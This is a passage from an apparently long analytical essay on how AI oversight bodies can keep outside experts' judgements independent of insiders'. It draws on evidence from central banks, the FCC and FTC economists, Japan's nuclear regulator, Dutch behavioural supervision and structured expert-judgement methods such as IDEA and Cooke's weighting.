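Other experiments measure deference itself. In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked people questions such as the date of a historical event, showed them another person's answer and let them change their own. How far people moved toward the other answer shows how much weight they gave it. For example, someone who first says 1850, sees 1870 and changes to 1855 has moved a quarter of the way.

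On average, people gave their own opinion more weight than advice. People who knew more about the subject gave advice less weight, and so did people whose first answer was further from it. Taking advice made answers more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if people had given it more weight.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) varied how much practice the advisers had. People gave more weight to advice from advisers with more practice than themselves, but also moved a little towards the advice of those with less, perhaps because it seemed rude to ignore them.

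In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the adviser. If the three outsiders in the nine-member example did the same, the panel would be equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, compared with 2.14 if they did not move and 1.55 if all nine members were insiders. That much deference would preserve most of the benefit of including outsiders. But the people in Yaniv's experiments were judging advice from strangers, who were often no better informed. A nuclear engineer who hears six machine-learning researchers agree about a training method would probably move much further, and would often be right to do so.

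People respond to how expert the adviser seems. A researcher who has trained a dozen large models has experience that bears mainly on how the models work, but may seem equally authoritative about how many criminals would use them.

Meetings add pressures that these experiments leave out. Gai describes members who keep their doubts to themselves when they hear one speaker after another agree with the Governor, because they want to look well informed and because being wrong with others is safer than being wrong alone. According to theoretical work that Gai reviews, letting junior members speak first to counter this can backfire when members differ widely in expertise, because the more capable ones then have a reason to hide what they know.

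Outside members may be more likely to go along with insiders if they work among them full-time. A study by Bhattacharjee and Holly, which Gai summarises, estimated who influenced whom on the Bank of England's committee. The full-time external members, such as Kate Barker, influenced their colleagues least and were most open to influence from them. Stephen Nickell, an external member and a professor, was among the most influential members. Only a few members worked full-time, so personality could explain the difference. If the result holds more widely, it is bad news for AI oversight bodies, where most outside recruits are full-time staff. Gai thinks external experts are probably most effective if they stay outside the institution.

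Gai also cites how external members at the Bank of England voted in their first year as an example of going along with insiders, but their votes matched those of internal members only on average.

### When the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

An organisation could try to discourage deference by making members answer for what they say. The US Federal Reserve did this almost by accident. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, brings together officials from Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Members knew staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, but most believed the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the Fed had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish them about five years after each meeting.

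Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used this change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They had word-for-word records from before and after the disclosure, and members in the earlier period had spoken without expecting anyone outside to read their words. The researchers used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about, then compared how newer and longer-serving members changed. Newer members had more of a reputation to build, so publication should have affected them more, while changes in the economy affected everyone.

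Each meeting had one discussion of the economy and another of interest rates. In the first, which members could prepare for at home, newer members began to cover more topics and cite more figures. In the second, which depended more on responding to others, they took less part in the debate and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. Publication therefore made them better prepared but also more inclined to conform.

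To judge which effect was stronger, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others said later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the extra preparation outweighed the conformity. But a well-prepared, influential member can still spread a mistake. In a less encouraging study of the same episode, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

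The newer members were mostly economists and experienced central bankers, so they were new to the committee but not to the subject. An outside recruit would probably feel both effects more strongly, since careful preparation can make up for part of a gap in expertise, but having to argue with specialists without preparation exposes it. Oversight bodies should therefore not assume that recruits who bring excellent written comments will defend them when challenged.

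### Boards with too many bankers

The Australian panel wanted more experts on the board, but Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When Experts Become Liabilities*, found that expertise can also do damage. They studied small local banks in the United States and recorded what share of each bank's directors had made their careers in banking. Among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, for example because they were growing rapidly, those with a larger share of bankers were more likely to fail. The same was not true of banks in more predictable conditions.

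Almandoz and Tilcsik suggest three reasons. Experienced bankers may hold on to ways of thinking that worked in the past, and may be too confident in their own judgement. They may also argue less with each other, since each assumes that a fellow professional knows what they are doing. Deference can therefore be a problem among insiders as well as timid outsiders. A lawyer or a doctor on a bank's board can ask why a loan is safe without seeming to question a colleague's competence.

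Nobody assigned these directors at random. A bank that planned to expand aggressively may have recruited bankers to help it, and that plan could have caused both the hiring and the failure. Findings on larger banks in the financial crisis are mixed. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Hau and Thum (2009) studied Germany's 29 largest banks and found that those whose supervisory boards had less financial experience made bigger losses.

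The German and Australian evidence suggests that a board can have too little expertise to supervise anyone, and the two American studies that it can have so much that nobody asks basic questions. The best balance probably depends on the work. A local bank's directors can understand most of its loans with some effort, so a doctor who pays attention may soon ask sensible questions. A test of whether a model is hiding its abilities is much harder to follow. But Almandoz and Tilcsik found the harm from too much expertise where conditions were uncertain, and frontier AI is at least as unpredictable as a fast-growing local bank.

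### Learning enough to question a specialist

Outsiders might be able to learn enough to challenge insiders without becoming insiders. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the best-known account of how, most fully in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it. Someone with only interactional expertise could not build an experiment but can follow an argument about it, joke about it, and notice when an answer is evasive.

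Collins tested the idea on himself. Since the early 1970s, he had studied physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but he had never worked as a physicist. In an experiment published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist separately answered seven technical questions. Nine other researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose Collins.

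Collins, Evans and colleagues ran similar tests on larger groups. Colour-blind people, who spend their lives among people who talk about colour, could pass as having normal vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, because few of them had spent much time with people who have it. Collins and Evans concluded that fluency comes from long conversation with practitioners. They argue that reading is not enough, since published papers leave out which results specialists privately doubt and which disputes they consider closed.

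If they are right, a cryptographer or an aviation engineer could learn to question machine-learning researchers without ever training a model. The coding tests and experience of training models that some AI oversight posts demand would then be a poor way to identify people who can do this. But three decades of fieldwork is far more than any recruit has time for, and a physicist's question about detectors is likely to stay relevant longer than a question about this year's training methods. The experiment also tested only whether Collins could sound like a physicist, not whether he could find a mistake that physicists had missed.

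AIDS activists in the United States came closer to doing that. In the late 1980s, some taught themselves virology, immunology and the statistics of drug trials by reading, attending conferences and arguing with researchers. As the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996), they persuaded many researchers that the rules of their drug trials were unrealistic. For example, trials often excluded patients who were taking other medicines, although most people who would eventually use the drug being tested took several. The activists knew from experience how patients behaved, and they had learned enough of the researchers' language to explain why that behavior mattered. Within a few years they had seats on official committees.

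Epstein also reports that the activists who had mastered the science began to see some questions as the researchers did, and grew apart from the activists who had not. An AI oversight body may face the same trade-off, because talking with insiders gives recruits the confidence to object but also exposes them every day to the assumptions they were hired to question. Nobody has measured how quickly recruits' errors become more like the insiders' as they grow more fluent in the field.

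The insiders could do some of the learning instead. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land received radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists at first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for decades. The scientists had relied on results from different soils and paid little attention to farmers who knew how sheep grazed on the hills. The farmers could not express their expertise in the scientists' terms. Collins and Evans argue that the scientists should have learned enough about hill farming to understand them, or found someone who could translate.

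Brian Wynne, the sociologist whose fieldwork made the case famous, objected in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans look for the people best qualified to answer a technical question but take for granted that the experts have asked the right one. Fluency in machine learning may therefore help a recruit spot a badly designed safety test without helping them notice a danger the oversight body has overlooked.

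## What happens when a regulator hires a second profession?

Whether outsiders go along with insiders depends partly on their employer's choices, such as where they sit, who appraises them and who reads their advice. American regulators have argued about these choices for decades, because many employ a few economists alongside far more lawyers. The lawyers write the rules and bring the cases, so they are the insiders. The economists are in much the same position as virologists at an AI oversight body.

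### In the team or in a separate office

A divisional organisation spreads a profession among the teams it advises, often under managers from another profession, while a functional organisation gives the profession its own office and managers. Luke Froeb, Paul Pautler and Lars-Hendrik Röller, economists who had all worked for competition agencies, compared the two in *The Economics of Organizing Economists* (2009).

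Klein (2008), in *The Economics of Organizing Economists*, quotes the main conclusions about how regulators organize their economists. A separate office of economists produces better analysis, but the analysis may miss the legal questions that matter, and the office has more trouble communicating it to the agency's leaders. Economists who work inside the legal teams help them decide faster, but their analysis is likely to be worse, and less of it may reach the leaders.

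A team usually sends its director a single recommendation, which can hide disagreement between its members. Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and a biologist on the same team thinks there is a 50% chance. If their manager settles on 30%, the director receives the same figure as from a team whose members both said 30%, and so doesn't know to ask why the researcher and the biologist disagree.

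*Reorganization of Economists at the FCC* (Ellig, Leighton and McHenry, 2025) describes a similar model by the political scientist Thomas Hammond, who imagined a foreign ministry with political and economic officers in every region. If both kinds of officer report to a regional manager, the manager settles their disputes and the minister may never hear the economists' side. If each profession has its own division, serious disputes reach the minister. The difference matters most when the same dispute recurs, because five regional managers could each overrule the same objection from their own economist without anyone at the top noticing the pattern.

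A separate office can also lose information if its head imposes one view on everyone in it. In the earlier example of six insiders and three outsiders from different fields, the panel was equivalent to 2.29 independent judges. If all three outsiders had to report the view of one of them, that number would fall to 2.01. This is still much better than 1.50, the figure when the outsiders defer completely to the insiders.

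Froeb, Pautler and Röller preferred mixtures of the two arrangements, such as a separate office whose economists have close links with the lawyers at every level. The AI Security Institute's chemical-biological team, where virologists work beside machine-learning researchers, looks more like the divisional arrangement, although its job adverts don't make clear who manages whom.

### Sixty economists among six hundred lawyers

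The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephones and broadband. Its five commissioners, all political appointees, vote on rules that the staff draft. In 2017 the staff included about 600 lawyers, 300 engineers and 60 economists. Most of the economists worked in bureaus that each covered an industry, and most reported to people who were not economists. The bureaus had chief economists, but the other economists did not report to them.

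Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, complained in April 2017 that the agency's economists worked in isolation, that colleagues often sidelined them, and that the agency made little use of cost-benefit analysis. He proposed a separate office, which four economists and three lawyers planned after 80 interviews, 48 of them with former FCC leaders and people from outside the agency.

Tim Brennan, the FCC's chief economist in 2014, agreed about the problem but disliked the solution. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Bolstering Economics at the FCC* (2017), he warned of a "Siberia" effect: economists gathered in one place would be easier to ignore. New business arrives in the bureaus, so economists elsewhere would hear about it too late to influence its direction. Brennan also doubted that the FCC would match the success of the separate economics offices at the competition agencies. Lawyers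 at those agencies have a reason to listen to economists because courts review competition cases on economic grounds, but courts do not review FCC decisions that way.

Brennan would have left the economists in the bureaus but had them report to other economists, which would have protected them from managers who wanted a particular answer without taking them away from the work. The Technology Policy Institute's reply, *Further Thoughts on Economics at the FCC* (2018), pointed out that agency economists routinely risk being ignored anyway when their analysis contradicts what policymakers want.

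After reading the draft order in January 2018, Brennan objected that it did nothing to make the bureaus use the new office's work (the Technology Policy Institute's *FCC’s Office of Economics and Analytics*). He suggested barring the FCC from proceeding with a rule until the office had given its opinion.

The rules that the commissioners adopted later that month do require the office to prepare a cost-benefit analysis of every rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, check every rule before release, and advise the commissioners on significant economic issues in anything they propose. The office has no veto. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that no statute requires the FCC to do cost-benefit analysis, so a future majority of commissioners could presumably drop the requirement.

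The office opened in December 2018. In its first year it reviewed everything that other parts of the agency sent to the commissioners for a vote, which could be two dozen items a month. Some, such as a fine for failing to light a radio tower, had no obvious economics in them. The chairman's office didn't draw up a list of items worth reviewing because only economists knew enough to write one. Lawyers were sometimes surprised that their proposals raised economic questions. Once the economists had seen the full range of business, they agreed with the bureaus on which kinds of item could get a quick check.

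This order of events is useful for AI oversight. If machine-learning staff decide which evaluations need a biologist's opinion, they will miss some for the same reason the lawyers did. Letting the biologist see everything for a year is expensive, but it can reveal what the machine-learning staff do not recognise as biology.

### What changed and what nobody measured

The clearest change was in who managed the economists. All but a few managers now have PhDs in economics, both among the office's leaders and in the two divisions where most of the economists work. Each item sent to the commissioners has a cover memo recording whether it raises significant economic issues and whether the office thinks the draft deals with them properly. One economist said in 2019 that the job used to be supporting the chairman's decisions, but "now I'm much freer to speak my own mind".

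The FCC's working group had wanted each bureau's chief economist to stay in the bureau as a link to the new office. Instead, the leaders moved them into the office, partly because two sets of economists might have clashed. This separated the economists more completely from the bureaus and left the links between them dependent on personal relationships. Ellig and colleagues say these relationships varied, and that some bureaus found the economists' input less relevant and less welcome than others did.

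They do not report how often the office objected to a draft, how often the commissioners changed one as a result, or whether decisions improved. They call the office a "bet" on future benefits. Their main example of what good economics can achieve is auctioning radio frequencies, which has raised more than $100 billion for the US Treasury. But FCC economists developed that idea in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the reorganisation. The auctions are good evidence that economists can be valuable to a regulator, but if anything they count slightly against the need for the new office.

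All three authors had a stake in the story. Jerry Ellig was the FCC's chief economist from July 2017 to July 2018, while the agency was designing the office. Wayne Leighton works there. Giulia McHenry used to lead it and now works for AT&T, a company the FCC regulates. They know details that an outside researcher would struggle to find, but they are unlikely to have looked hard for failures.

A dispute in 2024 shows how hard it is to judge the office's independence from outside. The FCC was about to restore net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. An economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank, had published a study finding that such rules reduced investment. The FCC's draft order criticised the study, and McHenry then filed a letter about the staff's attempts to replicate the findings with revised data. The economist replied in a paper for the Phoenix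 Center (2024) that the effect remained large and negative with a valid comparison group. The letter would look much the same whether McHenry's staff had reached their view independently or were defending a decision the chairwoman had already made.

### The office in 2026

The office has remained through two changes of party in the White House. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that Jonathan Williams, an economics professor, would be its chief economist and head the office. Until then the chief economist had usually been an academic visiting for a year or two. Combining the posts gives the adviser control of a staff. It also makes one appointee of the chairman responsible for both the analysis and the advice. The chairman, Brendan Carr, said he looked forward to drawing on that advice "as we advance the Commission's agenda".

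In March 2026 the commissioners voted to delete 18 old rules, which the FCC described as procedural rules managed by this office and the international affairs office. The economists' duties are in a different part of the code, and FindLaw's copy still included the $100 million requirement in June 2026.

The office had the equivalent of 103 full-time staff in 2025, including lawyers and data specialists, and a budget for 100 in 2026. The FCC has asked Congress for 92 in 2027, a proposed cut of 8%, which is almost exactly the same as for the whole agency. Judging by the budget, the agency has neither favored its economists nor sidelined them.

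### Comparing agencies

Ellig also studied how other American agencies organise their economists in *Agency Economists* (2019), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Ellig reviewed earlier research and interviewed economists and others who work on regulations at six cabinet departments and two independent agencies. Ellig's summary in The Regulatory Review, *Improving Economic Analysis by Reorganizing Agencies’ Economists* (2020), describes three arrangements.

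| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: a separate economics office | Economists check each other's work and face less pressure to justify decisions already made | Rule-writers find the analysis less relevant and easier to ignore |
| Divisional: economists in the office that writes the rules | Economists know the issues and join early | Managers press for a convenient answer, and advice may not reach the top |
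| Hybrid: economists in the rule-writing office, with a central office that reviews their work | A second group of economists checks the analysis | Economists may harm their careers by telling the central office about flaws |

Agencies try to reduce the risks of whichever arrangement they have. Those with a separate office for economists put them on rule-writing teams from the start and may require the chief economist's signature. Those with economists already in the teams may have senior economists supervise them. In either case, the economists have one manager from their own profession and daily contact with the other profession, so which office they belong to matters less than one might expect.

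The only statistical evidence comes from a 2019 FCC working paper by Ellig and Catherine Konieczny. They compared the quality of agencies' regulatory analyses using two measures, according to AEI's *Economists at the Federal Communications Commission study economists!*. One was based on several economists' assessments of how thorough each analysis was, and the other came from an academic study. Executive branch agencies with separate economics offices were more likely to produce good analyses, Ellig reports in Truth on the Market's *Chairman Pai’s Organizational Legacy* (2021).

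This is a correlation, and agency leaders who care about economics may both create a separate office and pay for better analysis. A thorough analysis can also reach the wrong answer or have no influence. The FCC's new economics office also had an interest in the result when it published the paper, four months after opening. Next TV covered it under the headline *FCC Economics Office's First Conclusion: Office is Justified*.

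The law professor Peter Strauss criticized the report on other grounds. He thought its most important evidence was three case studies, all of independent agencies, and that these could not support conclusions about departments under the president's direct control. Ellig, in *Response to Comments of Peter Strauss on Ellig Study*, answered that most of the published interviews came from such departments, and that the statistical study used two comprehensive datasets. In the end, ACUS recommended ways to improve every arrangement and endorsed none over the others, which seems about right given the quality of the evidence.

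### A separate office that still bends

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has had a separate economics bureau for nearly all of its history, so it shows what can go wrong after a profession has its own office and managers.

FTC economists have two conflicting jobs, which Pautler (2015), in *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics*, calls wearing "two hats". They help the lawyers build a case, then advise the commissioners on whether to bring it. An economist may spend months strengthening a case that they consider a poor choice. Pautler, who worked in the bureau for more than 35 years, says that the bureau's strength has depended on the preferences of the FTC's leaders, developments in economics, and the mood of the times.

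Joshua Wright, a commissioner who had worked in both the economics bureau and the competition bureau, thought the main problem was that lawyers outnumbered economists. In a competition case, one or two economists usually sign the economists' memo, while six to a dozen lawyers may sign the lawyers' memo, backed by their managers. Wright (2015) points out in *On the FTC’s Bureau of Economics, Independence, and Agency Performance* that an economist who disagrees has to argue with all of them, and may end up with strained relationships and fewer chances to work on later cases.

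Wright described what he called the "compromise recommendation". An economist finds that a merger could harm competition but probably won't, then recommends a settlement, in which the companies accept conditions, instead of going to court. This recommendation doesn't follow from the analysis, because the FTC needs reason to believe that harm is likely before it can accept even a settlement.

A count of dissents would miss this kind of deference, in which the economist's analysis remains independent and only the conclusion shifts towards the lawyers' view. Similarly, a biologist at an AI oversight body could write that a model's advice would fail in the laboratory, then agree to call the risk "moderate" because everyone else wanted to. Only someone who read the analysis alongside the final rating could spot the discrepancy.

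Wright gave no figures for how often this happened, saying only that it was "not uncommon" in his experience. He added that economists often disagreed openly and that most recommendations were unaffected. He thought the innocent explanation, that economists did not know the legal standard, was unlikely. Wright was an economist arguing for more economists, so he had an interest in the conclusion, and the FTC's lawyers might have described the same settlements as reasonable caution.

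His remedies included doubling the number of economists and letting them publish their own explanation of each settlement without the commissioners' approval. He also suggested that, before anyone discussed a settlement, both professions should say whether the companies had broken the law. This last idea requires almost no extra resources, and it would make the compromise harder because the economist would already have said whether the companies had broken the law.

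Wright also criticised the habit of choosing academics to run the bureau for one or two years, because they would leave before any effort to strengthen it paid off. He accepted, though, that a professor with a job to go back to may be more willing to take an unpopular position. Economists who studied the Bank of England made a similar suggestion about professors on its interest-rate committee. Wright would have put a career economist in charge of the bureau, perhaps with the visiting academic in the chairman's office.

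Hiring more economists would not have helped the FTC in 2021, when a new majority of commissioners withdrew its guidelines on vertical mergers. These mergers combine companies at different stages of the same supply chain, and they can lower prices because the merged company adds one markup where the separate companies each added their own. The majority said that economic theory predicts this only in very specific circumstances. Carl Shapiro and Herbert Hovenkamp, prominent competition scholars, called the statement "flatly incorrect" and wrote that the majority appeared not to have consulted the FTC's own economists. *Organizational Form and Enforcement Innovation* (Froeb, Kobayashi and Yun, 2023) repeats the criticism.

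Froeb and Kobayashi are former directors of the bureau, so they were unlikely to approve of leaders who bypassed it. The majority also wanted to move away from the case-by-case economic analysis that the bureau existed to supply, and elected governments are entitled to change policy. But if the majority really did not ask the bureau, its independence was no help, because a separate office can protect what specialists write but leaders still decide whether to read it.

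### A seismologist with a vote

Economists at the two American commissions can only advise, but Kunihiko Shimazaki, a retired seismologist from the University of Tokyo, had a vote at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Japan created the authority after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and Shimazaki became one of its five commissioners in September 2012. He led its reviews of earthquake and tsunami risk and was the only seismologist among the commissioners.

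Earth scientists had warned Japan's nuclear industry before, but only as advisers. In 2002 a government panel under Shimazaki concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea boundary that runs past Fukushima. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a panel advising the previous regulator that the Fukushima plant's owner had neglected a huge tsunami in 869. The plant still lacked adequate defences when a tsunami struck in March 2011.

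Shimazaki changed decisions as a commissioner. Japanese rules do not allow essential parts of a nuclear plant to stand on an active fault. He and four outside specialists examined the ground at Tsuruga, on the west coast, and concluded in May 2013 that a fault under the second reactor was active. The authority accepted their finding despite the owner's protests. The reactor never restarted, and after a further review the authority formally refused permission to restart it in November 2024, its first such refusal.

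At the nearby Ohi plant, Shimazaki and his staff pressed the owner to assume that three neighbouring faults could move together. The owner raised the shaking the plant had to withstand from 700 to 856 gal (gravity is about 980 gal). Shimazaki did not oppose every reactor. Another group he led found that a disputed fault at Ohi was not active, and the authority approved its first restart, at the Sendai plant, days before he left.

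Shimazaki served only two years. The first commissioners had terms of different lengths, and the government did not reappoint him when his ended in September 2014. Power companies and some ruling-party politicians had complained that his reviews were too strict, and many commentators blamed the complaints for his departure. But his term had expired on schedule, so they may not have been the reason. His successor, Akira Ishiwatari, was a geologist. A nuclear engineer joined the commission at the same time, replacing a former diplomat.

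Shimazaki still had his expertise in 2016, but he no longer had the vote he had held at the authority two years earlier. After the Kumamoto earthquakes that April, he warned that a formula used for Ohi could seriously underestimate the size of earthquakes on steep faults. The authority's staff recalculated the shaking, Shimazaki disputed their method, and in July the commissioners decided to keep the formula.

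The accident explains part of his influence. The public wanted strict regulation, and the authority introduced tougher rules in July 2013, so another commissioner might also have stopped Tsuruga. But somebody had to examine a trench and decide whether the fault was active. Nuclear engineers could not do that, so the insiders had good reason to defer to the outsider. An AI oversight body would have a similar arrangement if it gave a biologist the final decision on laboratory questions.

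When one specialist is in charge of a subject, colleagues are poorly placed to catch that person's mistakes. The four outside specialists at Tsuruga reduced this risk. Earth scientists also disagree with each other, as they did over the formula, so an authority with one seismologist may get only one school's opinion.

Ishiwatari, who led the later review of Tsuruga, did not always vote with the majority either. In February 2023, the authority voted 4–1 for new rules that would let reactors run for more than 60 years. He cast the vote against, saying that the change did not rest on new scientific knowledge and would not make reactors safer. It is only one vote, but the question was outside geology, his own field, which suggests that a recruit can act independently beyond their specialty even when their power to decide does not extend that far.

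### Psychologists in the boardroom

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. After the financial crisis it concluded that it had focused on capital and procedures and paid too little attention to how executives behaved. From about 2011 it hired organisational psychologists and other behaviour specialists into a small expert centre that worked alongside each institution's ordinary supervisors. This is close to what Ellig calls a hybrid, because the psychologists had colleagues from their own profession but did their assessments with the supervisors they advised.

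The psychologists studied how boards make decisions. They read minutes, surveyed and interviewed executives, and sat in on board meetings to see, for example, whether anyone contradicted a dominant chief executive. Where a financial supervisor might approve a risky takeover plan because the figures added up, a psychologist could notice that two directors had doubts they hadn't mentioned. The psychologists thus changed what the regulator investigated, while specialists hired to answer a machine-learning team's questions may never get the chance to do the same.

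There is much less evidence that the psychologists changed what happened at the banks. The central bank's own book about the method, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), presents cases written by people involved in the work, which readers can't check because they are anonymised. There seems to be no published comparison between institutions the psychologists assessed and similar ones they did not. A supervisor cannot easily order directors to speak up the way it can order a bank to hold more capital, so the psychologists depended mostly on persuading boards to accept their findings.

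The best sign of influence comes from Ireland, where the central bank examined the culture of the country's five main retail banks in 2018 with help from the Dutch supervisors. The central bank then required each bank to produce a plan to address the problems found. So the method led to formal demands, though a scandal over mortgage overcharging had already put the Irish regulator under pressure to act. The plans also don't prove that anyone behaved differently afterwards.

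Dutch banks continued to have serious failures while the psychologists were working. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a case over weak controls against money laundering between 2010 and 2016, and ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021 over similar failings. These cases are a harsh test of the programme, because watching a board's discussions is a poor way to find missing checks on customers, and nobody knows what the banks would have done without it. But they rule out any strong claim that supervising behaviour had fixed the sector's problems.

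Some of the central bank's psychologists left to work for banks. Mirea Raaijmakers, who edited the 2015 book, went to ING to lead its work on behavioural risk, and Wieke Scholten, another former member of the team, took a similar job at Royal Bank of Scotland. The psychologists were not purged, and no public dispute shows the central bank's leaders overruling them. The banks evidently thought their skills worth paying for, and an AI oversight body that trains biologists or psychologists to assess models should expect AI companies to think the same.

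## How can an oversight body keep and measure separate judgements?

To find out whether its recruits judge anything differently from the insiders, a regulator has to record what each person thinks before they talk to each other, then compare the records with what happens. Giving the recruits their own managers, or even a vote, is not enough to show this. Structured expert judgement, a family of formal procedures for collecting, scoring and combining experts' separate estimates, already includes most of these steps.

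Many of these procedures come from work on nuclear power. Reactors rarely fail, so engineers had too few accidents to calculate many of the risks from experience. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use expert judgement extensively to fill such gaps. Cooke and Goossens (1999) later wrote the *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* for the European Commission's directorate for environment and nuclear safety.

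### Estimating alone, then together

The Delphi method dates from the early Cold War. Experts answer a questionnaire alone, a facilitator shares everyone's answers without names, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it harder to follow the most senior person. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems more likely to improve when the experts see each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

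Hanea and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert makes a private estimate, the group discusses the differences openly, and each expert then makes a second private estimate. The experts don't have to agree, because the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically. The two estimates from each expert are what an AI oversight body would need to measure deference.

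### Cooke's test questions

A plain average gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Performance of Expert Judgement Methods with Expert Modelling* (Van Rooij, 2005) describes the usual version, in which experts give a low, a middle and a high figure for each question. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one.

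The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would, by chance, miss those proportions by at least as much as this expert did. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the true value by giving a wide enough range. The expert's weight depends on the two scores multiplied together.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. The first expert's ranges contain 16 of the true values, half above the expert's middle estimates and half below. Two of the remaining values fall below the ranges and two above, so the calibration score is about 0.62. The second expert's ranges contain only 12 of the true values, with four below the ranges and four above, for a score of about 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 100 times as much weight as the second.

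The evidence for these weights is fairly good, but weaker than it first looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison, in which Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, judged the results by the same formula that set the weights. It is fairer to set the weights with some of the questions and score the results on the others. Hanea and colleagues cite a review that did this, in which Cooke's weights did better in 54 of 73 studies.

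The choice of test questions also matters. The 2022 paper describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institute beat their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. If an AI oversight body tested everyone with questions about training runs, it would give a virologist's judgements low weight even on questions about viruses.

Cooke's method also scores each expert separately, so several accurate people with the same blind spot would all keep high weights. *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (Hartley and French, 2021) deals with this by grouping similar experts into clusters.

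### How similar are experts' errors?

Researchers at Delft have kept the data from dozens of these studies, which makes it possible to measure the similarity. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined the whole database and found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers. Where correlations were present, models that accounted for them produced better forecasts. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, list shared biases, backgrounds and experience as possible causes of correlation between experts.

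Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels with at least ten experts each, 698 people in all, and recorded where each true value fell within each expert's stated range of possibilities. On average, these positions correlated at 0.39 between experts. By the formula for the effective number of judges, nine experts with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

Members of ordinary forecasting crowds seem to have less correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlations at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.77 between three leading language models. These studies measure errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but people from one field seem to share more mistakes than a mixed crowd. Even so, a correlation of 0.39 is well below the 0.6 assumed for machine-learning insiders in the nine-member example.

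Cooke also found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value when everyone else's did tended to score well in well-calibrated panels and badly in badly calibrated ones. A director who sees nine similar estimates therefore learns little about whether to trust them.

Shared information may cause more shared errors than training does. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled two judges who base their opinions on several pieces of information, and found that the correlation between those pieces was central to how strongly the judges' opinions correlated. Recruits and insiders who all read the same test report may therefore make the same errors, even if their training differs.

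A large forecasting tournament offers some support. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project, which gave randomly chosen forecasters different kinds of training. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, they found that people with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. Members of the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. However, the training was a short course in forecasting, which can't shape someone's thinking as much as a doctorate, and people may not have been assigned to teams at random.

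### What discussion does

The closest precedent for the test suggests that discussion helps a panel more than it harms it, even though seeing each other's forecasts could make members' errors more similar. Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in another part of the same tournament, where 150 people answered questions about world politics over four years, usually in groups of about ten. The correlations within groups were "effectively the same" before and after discussion, while most people's accuracy improved. An earlier analysis, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, calls the loss of independence "relatively modest" and reports that better group accuracy made up for it.

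In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues found a similar gain when 76 people predicted 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish numbers. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate after discussion, 36 became more accurate. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate people were not among those other participants had recommended.

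Neither study had a control group that made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from participants reconsidering their first estimate. The participants also had less reason to defer than a lone biologist would have among machine-learning researchers. Hanea's groups ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, and nobody in them had built what they were judging.

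### Asking security specialists about AI

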